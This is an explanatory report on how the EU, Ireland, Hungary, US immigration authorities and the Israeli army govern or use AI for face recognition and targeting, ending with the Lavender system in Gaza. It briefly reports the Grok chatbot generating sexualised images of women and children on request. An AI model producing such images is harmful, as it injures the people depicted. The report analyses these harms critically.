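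A supplier that uses the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had wanted to abolish this registration. The legislators kept it but deleted two items from the form, including a short summary of the supplier's grounds. The entry will therefore name the condition the supplier relies on but not explain why it applies. National authorities can still demand the full assessment, but they must first suspect a problem, and the entry now contains less information that could help them spot one.

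A broader exclusion in Article 2(3) exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from both the bans and the duties, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. If police also use a defence system to look for burglars, the Act applies to that use.

### Police live face recognition under Article 5

Article 5 bans the police from using live face recognition in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three aims. The first is to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to act against a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to find someone suspected or convicted of an offence listed in Annex II that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison in the country concerned.

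Annex II has 16 entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking, environmental crime, and organised or armed robbery. It does not list theft, burglary or fraud, but membership of a criminal organisation counts if the organisation commits listed offences. Shaun Thompson's brother, who was wanted in London for breach of bail, would not have qualified on that ground. Because the four-year test uses national penalties, police in one country may be able to search for a suspect when police in a neighbouring country could not.

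Even for these aims, the ban remains in place until a member state passes a law that lifts it. That law may permit some or all of the three aims, and must set out how the police apply for permission. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and send a reasoned request to a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The court or authority must limit the deployment to the time, place and people strictly necessary. In an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected.

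The technology may serve only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual", which would be hard to reconcile with a London watchlist of 15,000 names. The authorities may not use a match as the sole basis for a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone. They must report each use to two national regulators, which send annual figures to the Commission. The EU's legislators, a national parliament, and a judge or independent authority all help decide whom the police may look for.

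The ban covers only "law enforcement", which the Act defines by reference to criminal offences. Using live cameras to find people who have overstayed a visa would fall outside the ban in a country where overstaying is not a crime. This use would still be high-risk under Annex III and subject to data protection law.

The ban also covers only real-time identification. Retrospective searches are classed as high-risk and are subject to weaker authorisation rules. When police search for a known suspect or convicted person, Article 26 requires them to request authorisation within 48 hours from a court or an administrative authority whose decision is binding. They need no authorisation for an initial search to identify a potential suspect, the kind that led to Alvi Choudhury's arrest, as long as the search is based on verifiable facts linked to the offence.

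### Ireland's "biometric analysis"

What a government calls its system matters because the rules on either side of the line are so different. In mid-2026 the upper house of the Irish parliament was debating the Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill 2025, which would let the national police use retrospective face recognition. The bill calls what the police may do "biometric analysis". Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill* explains that this covers sorting people into categories by their biometric data, identifying them, and using a known person's data to locate them.

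The AI Act has no such term. Róisín Á Costello, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, and Olga Cronin of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued that the term creates legal uncertainty, because the Act treats biometric categorisation and identification as separate activities with their own definitions. They also found that the bill lacked the Act's safeguards for high-risk systems. Alice-Mary Higgins, an independent senator, called the term a way to "sidestep" European rules on judicial approval.

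Jim O'Callaghan, the justice minister, answered that the Act applies directly in Ireland, whatever its parliament writes. He was right that a national label cannot take a system out of the Act. He added that identification involves comparing someone with a database, while analysis filters and sorts material to speed up an investigation. The Act defines identification similarly, as comparing a person's biometric data with data stored in a database.

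The distinction works less well for locating people. If police search a thousand hours of CCTV for one suspect's face, they are comparing biometric data to find a particular person, and one could reasonably call the stored footage a database. A court might eventually have to decide whether it is one. Until then, police will probably follow the Irish statute, so an ambiguous term in it could affect many searches.

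Ireland's position is also unusual because it does not take part in all EU cooperation on policing and criminal justice. Recital 40 of the original Act exempts it from the rules on live face recognition, and from the authorisation rule for retrospective searches, where they concern cooperation it has not joined. Higgins's argument about judicial approval may therefore be weaker in Ireland than elsewhere, and the safeguards in the Irish bill matter more.

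### Hungary's law on petty offences

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, took a week to change the law so that police could ban Pride marches and fine people who attended anyway. 444's *Mostantól utcai szemetelés miatt is büntethet a rendőrség köztéri kameraképek alapján* (2025) reports that the fines ranged from 6,500 to 200,000 forints and that police could identify attendees afterwards from camera images. Previously, police could use face recognition only for petty offences punishable by detention, such as theft or trespass. The new law allowed it for every petty offence, including littering and crossing at a red light.

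The central system was created in 2016 for use against terrorists and international criminals. It draws on photographs from identity cards, passports and driving licences, so most Hungarians were already searchable (Qubit, *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése*, 2026).

According to heise online's *Pride parades*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, argued that using the technology in this way would breach Article 5 even if Hungary invoked national security. She is clearly right about cameras that match faces during a march, because attending a banned march is not among the offences listed in Annex II. Her argument is weaker for searches made days later, which the ban does not cover. The Act treats short delays as real time to prevent evasion, but does not define "short" in minutes or hours. A national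 security defence looks weak in either case, because fining people for petty offences is hardly an exclusively national security purpose.

Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 with its largest crowd ever, and the police took no action against participants. Máté Szabó of TASZ, a Hungarian civil liberties group, told Qubit that people had still understood from the cameras that attending could lead to identification later.

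Orbán lost power in April 2026. Two months later, six organisations asked his successor, Péter Magyar, to restore the earlier limit on face recognition and then consult the public on which offences justify its use, according to 24.hu's *A Pride-ot betiltó jogszabályok visszavonását kérik Magyar Péter kormányától* (2026). By then the police had accepted that year's Budapest march. On 4 September, Qubit reported that the government had not changed the face recognition law.

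In October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the ban on LGBTQ content that the Pride ban relied on. Metro Weekly's *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (2026) and The Journal's *Hungary has finally ditched an anti-LGBTQ+ law that's caused controversy for years* both quote campaigners who wanted further changes, but neither mentions any change to face recognition, so the 2025 rule probably still stands. *Átalakítaná a rendőrség és a tűzoltóság működését a kormány* (Simon, 2026) reports that in November the government put out for consultation a package of policing laws, which it could use to restore the old limit. Fidesz had widened the rule to deter people from one march, but the wording covers every petty offence and would outlast the ban on Pride.

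### Who can change the lists

The Commission can add a use to Annex III by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the legislators have given it. Under Article 7, the use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed.

The Commission must assess risk against eleven criteria. They include how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, whether those affected can opt out, how much power the deployer has over them, what benefits the system brings, and whether other EU laws already provide a remedy. Another criterion is how easily someone can correct the outcome. The Act does not allow harm to health, safety or fundamental rights to count as easy to reverse, so a wrongful arrest would weigh heavily even if the police released the person the next day.

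Removing a use is somewhat harder to justify, because the Commission has to show that the system no longer poses any significant risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block an addition or a removal within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to amend the list.

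The Commission may not be able to use this power for another year. Article 7 is in the part of the Act that the 2026 amendment postponed, so read literally, it does not apply to Annex III until December 2027. However, another article gave the Commission the power for five years from August 2024, which could mean that the Commission can already use it. The five-year term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

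The Commission has no such shortcut for Article 5. To add, narrow or remove a ban, it has to propose a law, and Parliament and the Council have to agree on it. The same applies to the offences in Annex II and to any new area in Annex III. EU treaties allow legislators to delegate only the "non-essential" elements of a law, and a ban that restricts business, and sometimes expression, is hard to call non-essential. The slower procedure also prevents the Commission from loosening a ban within weeks, the way Britain's police chiefs loosened their face-matching threshold.

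Article 112 requires the Commission to review both lists once a year and report to Parliament and the Council. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also report on whether Annex III needs new areas. A finding that a ban is missing has no legal effect until it becomes legislation.

### The first amendment

The 2026 bans did not begin with a review of this kind. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill to simplify the Act and postpone some of it. The proposal contained no new bans.

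Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would digitally undress people in photographs on request. It produced sexualised images of women and, in some cases, children. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. During the negotiations that followed, the legislators added a ban to the omnibus.

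The final text refers to the spread of "nudification" apps, which had existed for years, and does not name Grok. The scandal is better seen as what prompted lawmakers to act then than as the only reason for the ban. Supporters of a ban also did not have to wait for the Commission to propose one, because a bill to amend the Act was already before Parliament.

The European Parliament (2026) adopted its first amendments on 26 March and its final position on 16 June. Between those votes, a dispute over AI in products covered by EU safety law delayed an agreement expected in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament's final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*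 (2026). The original high-risk duties would have begun less than a week after that.

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, except for lawful work such as criminal investigations and safety testing.

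The legislators had to word this ban so that it would not outlaw every image generator. A supplier breaks the rule if the system is meant to produce such material. It also breaks the rule if the system predictably can produce such material without significant technical modification and the supplier has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse. The recitals suggest filters on requests and outputs, among other measures. A general image generator with good filters therefore stays legal even if someone occasionally gets round them, but the supplier has to respond when it learns of this.

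A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity, so the rule does not cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate, and criminal law has to deal with that case. The Act instead puts pressure on the tool's supplier, which can stop far more images than a prosecutor can.

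The regulation also made it easier to look for bias. Previously, the Act gave only suppliers of high-risk systems permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for this purpose. That permission now extends to deployers and to suppliers of other systems, where this is strictly necessary and other data would not be adequate. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The new permission does not require deployers to check for bias.

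### Sixteen more months for high-risk uses

The duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices start in August 2028. The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, but several countries had also been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The standards detail how a supplier can meet general requirements such as accuracy or human oversight, and a supplier that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the law.

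The Commission had proposed that the Annex III duties begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. The legislators dropped this mechanism and made 2 December 2027 the fixed start date. Under the Commission's plan, the duties might have started earlier, but companies would have had only six months' notice, and the Commission would have controlled the timing. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but the standards may not be ready by then, and another delay in the standards could lead to calls for another postponement.

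The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the final vote, quotes the two members who led the negotiations. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, described the change as "pressing the pause button" and cutting red tape so that technology companies can grow in Europe. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the aim was legal certainty and that the structure of the Act had survived. Both statements have a sound argument behind them, since a company that has to guess what the law requires may spend a lot on the wrong measures, with no authority in place to correct it.

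Digital rights groups opposed the postponement because the people these systems assess have to wait for protection through no fault of their own. Employers, welfare offices and police forces can keep using high-risk systems in the meantime. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 also lose some of the advantage of doing so. Data protection and equality law still apply, but they do not require a supplier to test a system or document its limits in the way the Act will. The postponement would have been easier to defend if it had covered only the duties that depend on missing standards. An employer does not need a technical standard, for example, to assign a competent person to oversee a recruitment tool.

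### What happens to systems already in use

The later start also increases the number of systems that may never have to meet the duties. Under Article 111, as amended, whether a system must meet them depends on when it first reached the market or went into service, and on who uses it.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New from 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses) | At once |
| Older, for private users, no significant design change | Never |
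| Older, for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or on an earlier significant design change |
| Older, for private users, with a significant design change after that date | From the change |
| Part of the EU's large border and justice databases, in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

Under the original timetable, the supplier of a recruitment tool that goes on sale in March 2027 would have had to comply from the first day, but now it may never have to. According to the recitals, a supplier that lawfully placed one unit on the market before the deadline can also keep selling new units of the same type and model under the exemption, as long as the design stays the same. A welfare model that a city introduces in March 2027 would not have to comply until August 2030, by which time it could have been scoring applicants for more than three years.

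There are practical reasons to exempt existing systems. Deployers bought them legally, and making every system comply on the same day could interrupt services or force small suppliers to withdraw products that work well. Most software also changes often, so many suppliers will probably lose the exemption within a few years.

But the rule can discourage improvements. A supplier that redesigns its model to correct a bias may have to meet all the duties, while one that leaves the model alone does not. Whether a redesign triggers the duties depends on what counts as a significant change. The original Act equates this with a "substantial modification", which means a change that the supplier did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This test is awkward to apply to older systems, which may never have had such an assessment. Raising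 a threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 would probably not qualify, but retraining a model on reweighted data, as Amsterdam did, might.

Article 5 does not exempt older systems, so the new bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 applied to image generators that had been on sale for years as well as to new ones. A later addition to Annex III would apply less evenly, because Article 111 refers to a fixed date. If the Commission added a use in 2029, the Act, read literally, would exempt a private company's unchanged system from 2026 but not one from 2028, unless the Commission's measure provided otherwise. The exemption would cover the oldest systems, which have had the most time to cause the harm that led to the addition.

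## US immigration enforcement: face scanning moves from the border to the street

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Most of the rules on how federal agencies use AI come from White House memos, and agencies add their own directives. Officials can change both without a vote in Congress. In early 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) removed its face recognition limits from its website. That May, its officers began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces or fingerprints.

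Two parts of the department use the app. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which controls the borders, developed it and runs the matching. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, has used it since 20 May 2025, according to the *AI Use Case Inventory*, the department's public list of its AI systems. The public learned of it five weeks later from leaked emails, published in 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*.

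### What happens in a scan

Most of what outsiders know about the app comes from a Privacy Threshold Analysis, an internal form DHS uses to decide whether a new system needs a full privacy review. 404 Media obtained the document through a freedom of information request, and Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* describes its contents.

An officer photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service. If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints with the phone's camera and search IDENT, the department's main biometric database. A match can bring up the person's name, date of birth, immigration file number, and family relationships, and whether they may be a citizen or may have overstayed a visa. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that supports immigrants,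 adds that officers can see immigration judges' decisions, including deportation orders. ICE may later add commercial databases, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*.

The matching software comes from NEC, which also supplies the Metropolitan Police. ICE has no contract with NEC for it and gets the results through CBP.

People cannot refuse a scan, and officers give them no privacy notice. CBP keeps every photograph and fingerprint, along with the location, for 15 years, even if the search finds no match or the person is a US citizen. In London, by contrast, the police software immediately deletes a passer-by's face template unless it raises an alert.

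### From travellers to anyone an officer meets

CBP built the Traveler Verification Service to check people entering and leaving the country. DHS's privacy assessment, *Traveler Verification Service*, describes an earlier version that confirmed each traveller's departure and added it to their crossing history. If the system found no match, an officer could verify a foreign traveller's identity with a fingerprint scan.

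In leaked instructions, ICE told officers to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". By October 2025, videos showed officers doing this in public. In one, described in 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples’ Faces on the Street*, Border Patrol agents stop two young men on bicycles, apparently in Chicago, and ask one whether he has identification. One of them says he was born in the United States. The privacy form allows officers to collect data on people "regardless of citizenship or immigration status". Officers had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026, according to WIRED reporting summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

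Mobile Fortify has no watchlist to limit whom officers may look for, so in practice its targets are whoever an officer decides to photograph. Britain's immigration service, by contrast, uses watchlists for live face recognition, and its rules include safeguards for them, according to *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026).

Matching faces is also harder on the street than at the border. At an airport gate, CBP can compare a traveller with photographs of the people booked on the flight, which should include nearly every traveller. On the street, the software has to search far more faces, and the person may not be among them. The US government may never have photographed someone who crossed the border unseen, in which case any match would be wrong.

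False matches become more likely as a search covers more photographs. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in every billion pairs of different people. A search of photographs of 300 passengers on a flight would very rarely produce a false match. With 200 million photographs, nearly one search in five would produce at least one, unless CBP raised the threshold for a match. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) puts the collections behind the app at more than 1.2 billion face images, although a single search need not cover them all.

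### The missing directive

Congress never passed a law specifically allowing these street scans. The privacy form cites two general immigration statutes, both older than face recognition on phones, and links the app to President Trump's 20 January 2025 executive order on immigration enforcement. The department treats its general power to check immigration status as sufficient authority for the scans, much as British police rely on their common-law duty to prevent crime.

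The department's privacy officers wrote on the form that the app required a Privacy Impact Assessment and a public notice describing its records. ICE has not published a separate assessment for the app and relies instead on a 2019 assessment of its enforcement database. Biometric Update objects that the 2019 document discusses biometrics only for people ICE already knows. The objection is serious because officers use the app mainly on strangers.

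A stricter department-wide policy on face recognition had existed since September 2023. The policy, Directive 026-11, barred DHS from using the technology for indiscriminate or wide-scale monitoring, or as the sole basis for civil enforcement, and set up a process for approving each use. It also required tests for bias and let US citizens opt out of face recognition outside law enforcement, according to ID Tech Wire's *DHS Report Details Accuracy Rates in Federal Facial Recognition Programs* (2025).

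The directive was still on the department's website on 14 February 2025 but disappeared soon afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*. Taking it off the website did not necessarily revoke it, but WIRED reported from internal records that the department approved Mobile Fortify after removing its limits on face recognition and dismantling its central privacy reviews. The privacy form dates from 1 February, so at least some of the preparation took place while the directive was still online.

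The opt-out for citizens probably would not have helped the young men in Chicago, because a Border Patrol stop is law enforcement. The bias tests and the approval process would have mattered more. The department's general AI policy, Directive 139-08, still bars officers from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or civil enforcement penalties.

### Federal rules for "high-impact" AI

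The department's policies are subordinate to rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (memo M-24-10), issued in 2024 under the Biden administration, set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had to follow them by 1 December 2024 or request an extension, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*.

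The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which keeps the same basic approach. In it, OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. Human review alone does not remove a system from this category. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including biometric identification by law enforcement and searches that compare one person with many in publicly accessible spaces.

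For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions;
- assess its likely effects, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it;
- monitor it for harm, including violations of privacy and civil rights;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give people affected a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal;
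- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were meeting these requirements, and must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply. Like the EU's AI Act, the memo sets no maximum error rate. It also leaves most enforcement to the agencies themselves, whose chief AI officers track compliance and report to OMB.

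### What ICE reported

DHS published its inventory on 28 January 2026, eight months after ICE began using Mobile Fortify. ICE listed the app as deployed and high-impact, but marked pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, independent review, the fail-safe, the appeal process and user feedback as "in-progress". ICE was also still developing its monitoring protocols. It gave the same answer in the field for operator training, presumably a copying error, so readers cannot tell whether officers had been trained. ICE wrote that it would identify potential impacts during the assessment.

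ICE added that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the matching models and referred readers to CBP's entry. CBP's tests could show how well the software compares faces, but ICE would still need to find out how it performs on photographs its own officers take on the street.

The April deadline was then two months away, so unfinished paperwork was not yet grounds for shutting the app down. But the memo also requires an agency to complete the impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact system, and ICE had not done so.

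FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that DHS was among the departments still catching up after the deadline. In July, DHS published a revised inventory with most of the safeguards for high-impact systems filled in, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, asked what had happened between April and July to systems that had previously shown no safeguards. FedScoop's account does not mention Mobile Fortify. There is no sign that ICE stopped using the app, and in June it was reportedly planning to give local police a similar one, or perhaps the same one under another name.

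### Ways around the duties

Under M-25-21, an agency can lawfully keep using a system without completing the minimum practices in the following circumstances.

| Reason | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The use is not really high-impact | If the memo presumes it is, an official must explain in writing why it is not, and the agency must publish a summary |
| It is a pilot | Limited scale and duration; certification by the chief AI officer; safeguards where practicable; a chance to opt out when possible |
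| The chief AI officer grants a waiver | A written finding that a requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations; yearly review; a report to OMB within 30 days; a public summary |

DHS has relied heavily on the first. In its January inventory, it classed 51 active uses as high-impact and decided that another 46 were not, although the memo presumed they were, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps ICE find people's addresses. DHS argued that ELITE only produces standardised address data and that these data are not a principal basis for action against anyone.

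Testimony in an Oregon court suggests otherwise. Officers said that ELITE maps people with an "immigration nexus", a term that could cover naturalised citizens, and that its leads were generally not accurate. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that ICE used ELITE to identify areas where many such people lived. An address list can strongly influence which neighbourhood officers go to, even if it does not determine whom they arrest.

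ICE also moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status in July and deleted its safeguard entries, without explaining either change. The tool had been operational since September 2025.

A revision of Directive 139-08, in force since September 2026, also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult relevant officials and document the reasons. A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, so it cannot override M-25-21. The officer can, however, waive the directive's ban on using AI as the sole basis for an arrest, unless another law or policy imposes the same limit.

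In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects that waivers need no independent privacy review, notice to Congress or expiry date. An agency may need flexibility in unforeseen emergencies. That would justify temporary waivers, but it is a weak reason to let them run indefinitely without telling Congress.

### When a match outweighs a birth certificate

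According to the inventory, the app returns "possible matches". But Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in a statement to 404 Media that ICE officials told the committee they regarded an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they also told the committee that an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identified the person as an alien. ICE has not published such a rule, so the claim rests on Thompson's account. Biometric Update notes that reporters have documented officers sometimes treating a match as definitive even when people produced proof of citizenship.

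Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which built the app, is more cautious. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and other civil liberties groups pointed out in a letter (EPIC, 2025) that CBP checks federal identity documents when there is a problem with a match. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, does the same.

A CBP official testified that officers scanned a detained woman's face during an immigration raid and the app gave two different names, both wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and ICE and CBP do not appear to have published an error rate for scans on the street. The accuracy figures that DHS released in January 2025 were for earlier programmes. An error rate of one in 1,000 would have meant 100 wrong matches in the first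 100,000 scans.

The harm from a wrong match depends on what evidence can overrule it. Suppose officers scan 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the country unlawfully. The app correctly identifies 800 of the 1,000 and wrongly matches 45 of the other 9,000 to someone who is deportable, a false discovery rate of about 5% (45/845). If 30 of the 45 can show a passport or birth certificate and officers accept it, officers wrongly detain 15 people. If officers treat the match as conclusive, they wrongly detain all 45, even though the app's accuracy is the same.

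Officers can check a disputed birth certificate with the office that issued it, or take fingerprints, instead of trusting every document or every match. This may lengthen the person's detention, but it makes a wrong match less likely to lead to deportation proceedings. It also addresses an objection ICE could raise, that documents can be forged. If 40 of the 800 carried convincing forgeries, accepting every document would mean missing 40 people to avoid 30 wrongful detentions.

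A wrongful detention can also be hard to undo. In the Oregon operations, officers took the people they arrested to Tacoma, Washington. Someone wrongly matched might be far from family and documents before anyone reviewed the case. In January 2026, ICE was still working on an appeal process for the app.

### The defence and the objections

The department has said little publicly in the app's defence. When reporters asked about face recognition in October 2025, it said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", although CBP confirmed that its agents used the app. ICE gives the fullest justification in the inventory, saying that officers in the field often have limited information and must search several systems, and that the app helps them identify people faster, including victims who need protection. A quick, correct match could also help a citizen by ending a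 stop that would otherwise continue at an ICE office. ICE would strengthen that argument by publishing how often a scan led officers to let someone go.

Nine Democratic senators asked ICE in September 2025 to stop using Mobile Fortify, warning of errors, racial bias and a threat to free speech. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee complained that the department had deployed the app while it was still in beta.

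EPIC and its allies wrote that ICE's scans would be "just as disturbing" with perfect accuracy, because of how much personal data a face scan can reveal. Bloomberg News found that officers had used the image databases on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. More accurate software would address the objections about false matches and bias, but could make it easier to identify people at a protest. AI surveillance of Americans has also divided Anthropic and the Pentagon.

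### Lawsuits and bills

Several lawsuits concern the app or the operations in which officers use it. EPIC is suing the department in California for withdrawing a privacy policy for mobile apps. That policy had limited the collection of sensitive data and set up a procedure for approving exceptions, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes privacy policy for mobile applications from website*. In Minnesota, the American Civil Liberties Union has challenged racial profiling, warrantless arrests and stops without suspicion, including stops where officers used face recognition.

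On 27 February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai issued a preliminary injunction in the Oregon case after finding that ICE had probably made unlawful warrantless arrests. Officers had not properly assessed whether each person was likely to escape before officers could get a warrant. He wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farm workers lived. The ruling concerns the arrests and does not ban face scanning, but it limits what officers may do after a match.

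It is uncertain how far court orders will change ICE's practice. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases. Records from a lawsuit in Maine, brought by people who observe ICE officers at work, show that information ICE collects on its subjects can also feed into CBP's border screening, according to Kimery (2026) in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*.

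The app's use may also spread beyond federal officers. On 30 October 2025 CBP released Mobile Identify, a version for local police who help enforce immigration law. After a scan, it displayed instructions either to contact ICE or to let the person go. By early December it was no longer in Google's app store, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP provides facial recognition mobile app for local law enforcement*. In June 2026 ICE was planning a local police app that could reach more than 1,000 agencies, and it was unclear how officers would be trained or how someone could challenge a wrong match.

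Democrats in Congress introduced bills in early 2026 to restrict the technology. One from Thompson would limit the app to ports of entry, its original setting, and the ICE Out of Our Faces Act would bar ICE and CBP from using face recognition. The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass them first.

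## Lavender: choosing human targets in Gaza

The law of war requires armies to check their targets before they attack, because a person wrongly selected for an air strike has no chance to correct the mistake. Someone wrongly matched by ICE's app can at least show an officer a passport, even if the officer ignores it. In April 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers described how their army had used a system called Lavender to help choose people to bomb in Gaza. The military disputes much of their account, and nobody has published an independent test of the system.

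### The legal standard

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and aim only at combatants and military objects. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 50, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

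Israel has not joined the protocol. But the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in a 2005 study that distinction, feasible precautions and proportionality bind every state as customary law, and Israel says it follows them. The presumption of civilian status is less settled as customary law. The Red Cross concluded that when a person's status is in doubt, an attacker must carefully assess whether there is enough evidence to justify an attack, and may not automatically attack anyone who looks suspicious.

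States also disagree about which members of an armed group they may attack. Israel treats any member of Hamas's military wing as a lawful target, even one asleep at home. Red Cross guidance from 2009 limits such attacks to members whose continuing role is to fight, so someone who only recruits or handles money remains a civilian. Police officers and civil defence workers employed by Hamas's government are normally civilians under either view, unless they also belong to its fighting forces.

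None of these rules contains a number. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) points out that the law is vague about which precautions are feasible and how many civilian deaths are excessive, which leaves officers a lot of discretion. An army's own orders therefore have to specify both.

### The officers' account

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took some 250 hostages. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day. The six officers served in the war that followed. They spoke anonymously to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call.

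They said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Staff had trained it on data about known members to find people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, describes this type of system without naming Lavender. Its examples of suspicious characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving often, though people who have lost their homes in a war also change phones and move often.

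Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who has studied Lavender with the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, calls its method "positive-unlabeled learning" in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with netzpolitik.org. The developers have some confirmed members but no confirmed non-members, so everyone else is unlabelled. A high score therefore shows that a person's data resemble those of known members. Finding out how often such people are actually members requires checking a sample against better evidence.

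According to the officers, the army approved Lavender for general use about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, officers could treat a listing almost as an order, without looking at the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, identified as B., spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure it was a man, since the armed wings have no women. This check could not catch a man flagged by mistake, and B. said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

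B. said Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. Staff entered names into tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when a person seemed to have come home. The air force then bombed the house, often at night. It generally used unguided bombs for junior targets, to save the expensive ones. Two officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

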